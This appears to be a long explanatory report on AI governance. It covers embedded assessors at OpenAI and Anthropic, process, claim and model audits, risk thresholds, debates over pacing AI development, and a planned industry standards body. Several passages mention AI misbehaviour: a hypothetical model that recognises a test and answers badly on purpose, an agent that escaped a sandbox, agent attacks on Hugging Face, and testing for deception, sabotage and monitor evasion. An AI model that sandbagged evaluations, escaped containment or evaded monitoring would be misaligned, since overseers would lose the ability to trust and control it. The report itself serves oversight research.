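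- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than an auditor. Mowshowitz makes the same comparison and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor has an unusual conflict of interest when its client may want to buy it.

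Transluce details its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and says that its access does not match an employee's. The table compares these conditions with METR's at Anthropic.

| Feature | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve the individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee but uses Anthropic's models free. | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. |
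| What may it see? | Internal systems, with employee-like access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What may it publish? | Its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact evidence | Its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay out |
| Does anyone repeat the check? | Outsiders cannot, because Anthropic withholds the redacted evidence. | The terms do not provide for it, but a board committee receives the full findings. |

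The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives people, the board committee will hear about it, but the public will not.

Apollo also faces restrictions on talking to OpenAI staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

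Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. Under these rules, staff like them might have to tell the company they were talking to an assessor, and Apollo could publish their warning only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but as with factory workers, the people who know most may be afraid to come forward.

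EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, worry the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Readers may then treat an inconclusive assessment as a reassuring one.

The terms are still better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and its sample contract made its own terms confidential. Now OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the deal.

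### Auditing a process, a claim or a model

Equally honest assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same company because they audit different things. A process audit checks whether the company followed its own rules, a claim audit checks whether the evidence supports what the company says about risk, and a model audit tests the model itself.

Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and allows it to release any model that scores below 50%. Its latest model scores 30%. A manager signs off on the result, and the company announces that the model does not seriously help people trying to make such a weapon.

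A process auditor checks that the company asked all 200 questions, marked them correctly and got the signature, and then passes the company. A claim auditor notices that the questions test textbook knowledge and reports that a low score does not prove the model gives no practical help. A model auditor disguises the test as ordinary laboratory work and finds that the model is dangerous, even though the company followed all its own rules. The model had recognised the 200 questions and answered badly on purpose, and it will guide a novice through the difficult steps.

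METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are claim audits. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk from automated research was very low. Most of the relevant tests were already too easy for the model to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A process auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place, but would have had no reason to ask whether 16 people were enough. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, so readers could see how METR's opinion had developed.

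METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Model audits are harder for outsiders to carry out. Apollo Research has done some, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July 2026. But when OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if criminals retrained it, it asked outsiders to review its method and results rather than repeat its experiments. It said few organisations outside the major developers had the equipment and expertise to repeat them. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final experiments.

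### What the companies propose

A process audit could satisfy the White House accord even if a company's controls were weak. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Their work goes well beyond a process audit, but the other signers do not have to match it by 31 December or afterwards.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what five developers have proposed for the whole industry. Google wants established audit firms to conduct annual audits, which would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process, and it wants procedural protections for the audited companies. Anthropic's proposal has the most detail on keeping assessors independent and includes assigning them at random. Meta's main policy statement does not mention external audits, although its chief executive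 signed the accord.

Factory audits failed because their scope was wrong, because auditors depended on the factories, or because nobody could compel repairs. Every available arrangement for auditing AI developers leaves at least one of these problems unsolved.

| Arrangement | Scope | Incentives | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access | No fee, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement | None |
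| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI sets the limits | OpenAI chose them and decides what further access they get | None |
| Auditors due by 31 December | The company defines what its controls are meant to do | The company hires the auditor | None |
| Google's annual audits | Process only, at first | Weak if the developer hires the firm | Google favours certification over a government power to block releases |
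| Anthropic's random assignment | Depends on what assessors must check | Much better | Only if lawmakers also create the agency Anthropic wants, with power to block a release |

Google's plan would be the quickest to carry out, since large audit firms already have staff and procedures. But its audits are too narrow, which was also the weakness that mattered most at Rana Plaza, where auditors could do their assigned job without examining the columns. Google may intend to widen the audits later, but until then the invented company with its 200 questions would pass them.

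Anthropic's proposal follows the Gujarat experiment, but that experiment combined random assignment with a central fund and repeat measurements, so random assignment alone may not work as well. Anthropic does not yet follow its own proposal, because it chose METR itself.

### Why AI is harder to audit than a factory

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified assessors, and only a handful of groups have experience. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the six companies that signed the accord each wanted the effort METR put into one question at Anthropic, they would together need about 15 full-time specialists for eleven weeks, which is a small team for an accounting firm but a large one for this field. Repeating the work as a check would double the labor.

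More money could expand the pool of auditors. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report could hurt that business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One model is the common fund that paid for factory inspections under the Bangladesh Accord.

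Assessors also need to see trade secrets, which makes them a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and in May tried to reach its internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having assessors work on the developer's equipment reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the developer. Anyone who wanted to repeat their work would need the developer to grant the same access.

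Two factory inspectors who measure the width of a fire exit should get the same answer, but AI assessors have few measurements of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI partly addresses the shortage of testable claims, because it tests four written ones, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but the lack of settled methods remains.

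METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a result can depend on the method. Its central result was that scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

The choice of auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five honest auditors prefer different methods, which would put the same company's acceleration at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the company must add safeguards if the figure is 2 or more. If the company can choose its auditor and knows roughly how each one works, it can choose the one who will report 1. If the auditor is assigned at random, the company has a three-in-five chance of having to add safeguards, and the average result is 2. A repeat check would not help much, because a second auditor's result of 2.5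 would not prove that the first auditor was dishonest. Publishing the methods would help, because readers could then see how much of a result came from the choice of method.

AI models also change faster than most factories. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter, while Google's audits would be annual. If METR's central estimate is right, a company like Anthropic could make as much progress between annual audits as it would have made in about two years at the earlier rate. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures, which change less often than its models, than to judging whether the models are safe.

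### Does reputation keep nonprofits honest?

A nonprofit assessor's main asset is its credibility. If METR or Transluce approved a dangerous model and the public found out, donors, researchers and other developers would have little reason to work with it again. An assessor that doesn't charge developers also doesn't risk losing a fee by reporting bad news.

The record so far supports this argument. METR announced that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and publicly disagreed about the early-warning threshold. In September, Transluce published evidence of attacks by OpenAI's agents, and two months later OpenAI agreed to give it access. One case cannot prove that assessors can safely criticize developers, but it suggests that developers may also want assessors the public believes.

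Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these will be harder to apply strictly because there are few experts.

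Reputation also works only if people can discover bad audits. TÜV Rheinland and Bureau Veritas had reputations to protect, yet outsiders learned how little their audits had covered only after a building collapsed. When a developer redacts the evidence, a careless assessment may look the same as a careful one. In Gujarat, reputation was evidently not enough to keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them.

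An assessor that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Without access, METR and Transluce would have much less to publish and less influence over how developers behave. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but the details are not settled. OpenAI will therefore see Transluce's findings from the six-week pilot while it can still decide how much access to offer next. Transluce may well report the same findings either way, but readers would have less reason to doubt this if a contract guaranteed the second assessment before the first began.

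## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable?

When auditors check an AI model against a capability threshold, they are using a limit that its developer chose. Developers understand their own models better than anyone, and they can change a rule much faster than a legislature. But a developer collects much of the profit from a risky release while other people bear most of the risk, and those people never gave it the authority to decide for them. Developers are therefore well placed to propose how much risk to accept, but not to make the final decision.

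### Same facts, different thresholds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a new model would earn its developer $10 billion and bring users another $5 billion in benefits. The model also has a small chance of causing a disaster costing $20 trillion. The developer is worth $1 trillion, so it cannot lose more than that.

The developer can expect to profit from the release as long as the chance of disaster is below 1%, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. For society as a whole, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if the chance is below 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300. Even if everyone agreed that the chance was 0.5%, a developer that cared only about profit would release the model, although the expected harm to society would be far greater than the benefit.

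Liability law can narrow this difference by making developers pay for more of the harm. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but both think liability is not enough on its own. In the example, even a developer liable for all the damage would run out of money after paying for a twentieth of it.

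A developer that ignored profit would still have to make a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A cost-benefit calculation gives equal weight to a dollar gained by a user and a dollar lost by a victim, who may never have used the model. Some people think it is wrong to expose strangers to even a tiny chance of mass death without their consent. Others reply that withholding a model that could speed up medical research also leads to deaths.

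### Who sets the thresholds now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have all left decisions about acceptable risk inside the company. Under Anthropic's policy as of 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff made recommendations to executives, whose decisions the board could reverse. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed the company's response when a model approached a threshold.

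The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board, so they could eventually replace directors who accepted too much risk. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, which partly addresses the worry that profit will influence decisions about risk. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to consult the trust about changes to the policy, but not to get its agreement. The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public has no more say over them than over Anthropic's executives.

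All three companies have revised their frameworks since first publishing them, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser.

| Company | Notable changes | What the framework allowed if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It also began to publish regular risk reports and dated safety goals. | The 2025 version let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. |
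| OpenAI | In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It also began to require written reports on whether safeguards were sufficient. | It could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind | In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended some safety reviews to models used only inside the company. | Its February 2025 version made adoption of its protections depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. |

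OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation within five months. They may have had different evidence, but their decisions also reflect judgements about which harms are severe enough to belong in a safety framework. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths might leave manipulation to ordinary product rules, while someone more concerned about democracy might treat it as a top priority.

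When Anthropic changed its commitments in 2026, it argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Time reported that the company now promised to delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and the risk of catastrophe significant. This promise leaves two difficult judgements to the company that would lose money by pausing.

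The clauses about rivals also rest on a reasonable argument. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, blocking the same help in another model achieves little. OpenAI also set conditions for weakening a requirement. It would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

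Even so, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a careless company's release creates a 5% chance of disaster, and five other developers each relax their safeguards because doing so adds only one percentage point. Together they double the risk to 10%, though each thinks it has done little harm. The least careful company has then lowered everyone's standards, even though nobody was persuaded that its own standards were acceptable.

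### What counts as crossing a threshold?

Companies also have to interpret the thresholds they write. Anthropic has one for when AI doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, and it announced in a filing to investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it believed, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's direction.

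Anthropic was being cautious here, since it did not wait for proof from a current model, but it had also changed the rule it was applying. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to its policy. A company that finds its models near a threshold has learned more about where a sensible one would be, but it also has a new reason to move the threshold.

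### How fast should AI develop?

Thresholds usually apply to one model at a time, but there is also a dispute over how fast the whole industry should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could leave people unable to understand or control them. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

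Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models provide far more to study, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

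He also acknowledges that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient waiting for a treatment might reasonably accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would, and a slower schedule requires somebody to choose between their preferences.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how much more capable than people AI can become. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check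 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The pause is some evidence that a developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals, although a temporary pause after an escape is much easier to justify than a lasting limit on models that seem to behave well. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies are not left behind.

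### A measure for the limits

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its scores and released Anthropic's own. But Kaplan objected that the loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It doesn't measure the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

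Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

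Kaplan also warned that a developer could change its training to worsen the loss figure without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. He would also track a model's capabilities after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

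Better measurements could settle much of this technical dispute, but not how high the capability score should be allowed to go. The form of the limit also matters to competitors. Suppose one company scores 120 and another scores 100. If both may improve by 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead, but if both must stop at 125, the second company can catch up. A company that sincerely wants to reduce risk can still prefer the rule that suits its position. OpenAI's common limits resemble the second rule, while Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considered Anthropic to be winning the race in September.

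### Zuckerberg's objection

Zuckerberg opposes any review of models before release. He proposes instead that companies give the government their models and technical staff while the models are still being trained. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Early access would help officials understand a model, but it would not give them extra time if they found a serious problem shortly before release.

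Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree partly about how far the United States is ahead of China. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his second essay. A month's delay would use up only a small part of a one-year lead, but if the lead were two weeks, Zuckerberg's warning would be much more persuasive. Better information about Chinese models and computing power could narrow their disagreement.

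But even an exact figure would not settle how much risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to make it less likely that an authoritarian government gets ahead. Amodei and Zuckerberg both run American companies and count American leadership as a benefit. Someone in Brazil or Kenya would be exposed to the same accident but might value American leadership less, and would have no vote under either proposal.

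### Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot reverse the decision. Both sides of the debate over publishing weights usually cite the danger of concentrated power. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman warns that a few companies or people could control AI, leaving everyone else without a say in how it affects society. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei naming AI companies themselves as a source of risk because they control large data centres and could influence millions of users. Publishing weights reduces that control because users no longer need a company's permission, but it also gives terrorists and criminals the same freedom.

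Tests like those OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss can help estimate how much risk publishing a model would add. Suppose everyone agreed, based on such tests, that publishing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 1.2%, and would also let thousands of universities and small companies use it without depending on a large developer. People would still disagree about whether to publish it, because they would put different weight on independence from large companies and on a small increase in the chance of many deaths.

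The larger companies have not settled the question either. Pielemeier and colleagues note that in July 2026 Google joined a statement endorsing open-weight models, while Microsoft acknowledges an unresolved tension between security and openness.

Another reason not to leave irreversible decisions to individual developers, even well-meaning ones, is that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that publishing a particular kind of model would be a serious mistake, and that ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Requiring all ten to agree would nearly remove the danger, but it would also let one overcautious company, or one protecting its sales, block a useful release. A majority vote would avoid both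 extremes, but competing companies would still be voting on a risk that falls mostly on other people.

### The case for letting developers decide

The best argument for letting developers decide is that nobody else is ready to do it well. Developers see a model's behaviour during training, know which safeguards are practical, and can revise a threshold as soon as a test turns out to be misleading. A government that fixed detailed limits in 2023 might have focused on model size and missed later improvements from reinforcement learning.

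A developer's rule can also serve as a provisional standard that others copy or improve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of safety goals the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to match all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, but outsiders can read the original wording in the archive and argue for a stricter version.

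Amodei believes competition for recruits can spread good safety practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this pressure may be real. But Amodei also accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

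Developers' knowledge and speed justify asking them to draft the rules, but not giving them the final say. An engineer can calculate how likely a dam is to fail without being entitled to decide how much danger the people downstream must accept. Karpf asks whether the public should let the industry police itself at all, and some of the industry's leaders seem to share that doubt. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* stated that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, though the company did not yet know how to design such a process. OpenAI's November 2026 post again left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

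Some smaller developers object to the larger companies' calls for regulation. Pielemeier and colleagues cite one of them, the Canadian company Cohere, which published a post titled *Who gets to define the rules for AI*. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow may hardly affect Google but could ruin a small rival, so companies of different sizes can disagree about it even if they all care about safety. Cohere has a stake in the matter, since its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared, but its objection is still a good reason not to let the largest developers settle the rules among themselves.

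### When do private rules count as legitimate?

Political scientists who study private rules use "legitimate" to mean either that a body has a right to make rules or only that people believe it does (Schleifer 2015, *Creating Legitimacy for Private Rules*). The public might trust a well-advertised safety framework that doesn't deserve it, or never come to trust a fair one.

In *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?*, Bernstein and Cashore (2007) mainly examined how people come to accept non-state rules. They treated political legitimacy as a community's acceptance of shared rule as appropriate and justified. Firms may first join a private scheme because membership benefits them. The scheme becomes fully legitimate only when firms and their critics treat it as the proper place to settle disputes and stop reconsidering after each decision whether they would be better off leaving.

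Developers' frameworks are a long way from that. Their clauses about rivals let developers weaken their rules when competitors' conduct makes strict ones less useful, and critics have no vote that would give them a reason to accept a decision they oppose. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll covers one country and does not show which thresholds people would choose, but it makes it hard to argue that the public has quietly accepted the pace that developers set.

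Schleifer identifies three standards that scholars use to judge whether private rules deserve acceptance: participation by those affected, expertise that solves the problem, and fair procedures. AI developers are strongest on expertise. The organisation behind a well-known label for sustainable fish also emphasised its experts, to compensate for giving other groups a smaller role. Expertise may be enough to justify a rule about how to count fish, but it cannot settle whom to put at risk.

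Fair procedures are rare in private schemes generally. Schleifer cites a study of 426 voluntary sustainability standards, of which only 30 had clear procedures for settling disputes. An AI developer could adopt one fairly cheaply. For example, it could have an independent panel hear outsiders' challenges to a threshold change, and publish the panel's reasons. The company might still reject the panel's advice, but it would have to do so publicly.

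### Would seats for critics work?

Forest certification gave environmental and social groups votes that timber companies could not override. AI developers could copy this by creating a joint council to set risk thresholds, with separate groups for companies, independent researchers and people exposed to the risks. A proposal would need a majority in each group.

Choosing the last group would be hard because an AI disaster could hurt almost anyone, whereas forest certification could recruit groups with a clear connection to forests. Companies might also choose critics who are unlikely to challenge them. Schleifer describes a comparison of 22 schemes that all called themselves "multi-stakeholder" but differed greatly in how many outside interests they included.

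Council members would need to see confidential test results, some of which could help people make weapons. A small group could read them under the same security rules as outside assessors, then explain its decision in general terms. Voting would also take time, but most thresholds do not need to change quickly, and a company could keep the power to stop a release immediately.

Getting developers to join is harder. Demand from retailers drew timber companies into the Forest Stewardship Council, but many still preferred the industry's own scheme. AI customers do not yet demand anything similar. A developer could leave a council as soon as it lost an important vote, and DeepSeek or a new company might never join.

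A narrower version would therefore be easier to introduce. Each developer could tighten its own thresholds freely but would need the consent of outside members to loosen them. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade its critics before dropping its promise to pause. The International Organization for Standardization is a partial precedent because it requires large majorities to change a standard. But a company that expected to need permission to loosen a threshold might set a weaker one at the start, so the outside members would also need a vote on the first version.

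## Which tasks need a body that developers cannot create alone?

Five oversight tasks require legal power: stopping a release, binding companies that never signed an agreement, investigating accidents across companies, compensating victims and coordinating across borders. A council of companies and critics might agree on a risk threshold, for example, but it could not stop a company that ignored the vote. Developers can do much of the preparation for these tasks, alone or through an industry body, by writing tests, exchanging warnings and setting money aside. But their agreements cannot give them the right to halt an outside company's product, search that company's records or make it pay.

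### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, "without government oversight". OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working on an idea from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch or published any rules.

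李 (2026) gives the fullest public account of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this testing. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies also have not explained what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

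The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. According to 李, officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further. The Authority may therefore be a first step towards public oversight, but nobody has promised that such oversight will follow.

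The Standards Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. FINRA's power comes from a federal law, the Securities Exchange Act, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas an AI company expelled by the Standards Authority could still release new models.

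Public supervision also protects the firms that FINRA punishes. When FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track hearing, a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. The court thought the Constitution probably bars a private body from putting a firm out of business without that review. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep a company out of the market, it would probably have to have a public agency supervise that body.

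The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, is a more encouraging precedent because no law requires membership. Utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade plants, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and charges less for well-graded plants. Simpson, Ortega and Trager conclude in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation.

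Even so, the institute sometimes needed the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. Nuclear utilities also had less to lose than AI developers do by being frank with one another. Most utilities sold electricity in separate regions, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers.

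| Feature | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA | Nuclear institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms join? | Undecided | Yes, if they deal with the public | No law requires it, but the industry's insurer does |
| Is there a public authority behind it? | No | The SEC supervises it directly | A separate regulator licenses and inspects the plants |
| What happens to a firm that disobeys? | Not announced | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the market | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, and a regulator that can close the plant |

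The Authority could still do useful work without these powers. It could write the common audit standard that the signers of the White House accord lack. Agreed definitions would also make companies' incident reports comparable.

### Stopping a release

A developer can withhold its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. An industry body can add a shared rule for when to withhold a model and independently confirm violations. It can then refuse to certify the model or expel the developer. That may be enough for a company that values its membership, but if the company values the release more, only a court or a public agency can stop it.

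In June 2026 three developers published plans for a federal body. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which some accounts call the Federal AI Regulation Organization. Anthropic (2026) wants a government agency with some way to block or deter dangerous releases. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving CAISI more money and authority.

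| Question | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of body? | Industry-funded, under a federal agency | A government agency | CAISI, made permanent by law |
| What happens before a release? | The developer attests that it followed its safety framework and tested properly. | The developer tests the model and publishes a summary. Independent evaluators regularly review its risk reports. | CAISI evaluates the most capable models. |
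| What if the model looks dangerous? | The body would enforce standards, but the paper names no power to block a release. | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models already in use. | CAISI recommends changes, and the developer decides. |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's job is "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish the finding and explain its response, but it could still release the model. Publicity might deter the developer, and the finding would be awkward evidence in a later lawsuit. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result.

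That makes CAISI's capacity important, but the agency has had trouble keeping a leader. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that its director, Chris Fall, left in July with no permanent successor in place. OpenAI proposes giving CAISI more funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers before it takes on mandatory evaluations.

Anthropic offers several options for the agency's blocking powers, along with ways to prevent abuse. One option would let the agency act only by suing the developer, with temporary orders for imminent catastrophes. Another would let it act only if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under this second option, the agency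 could not act on its own view of the risk.

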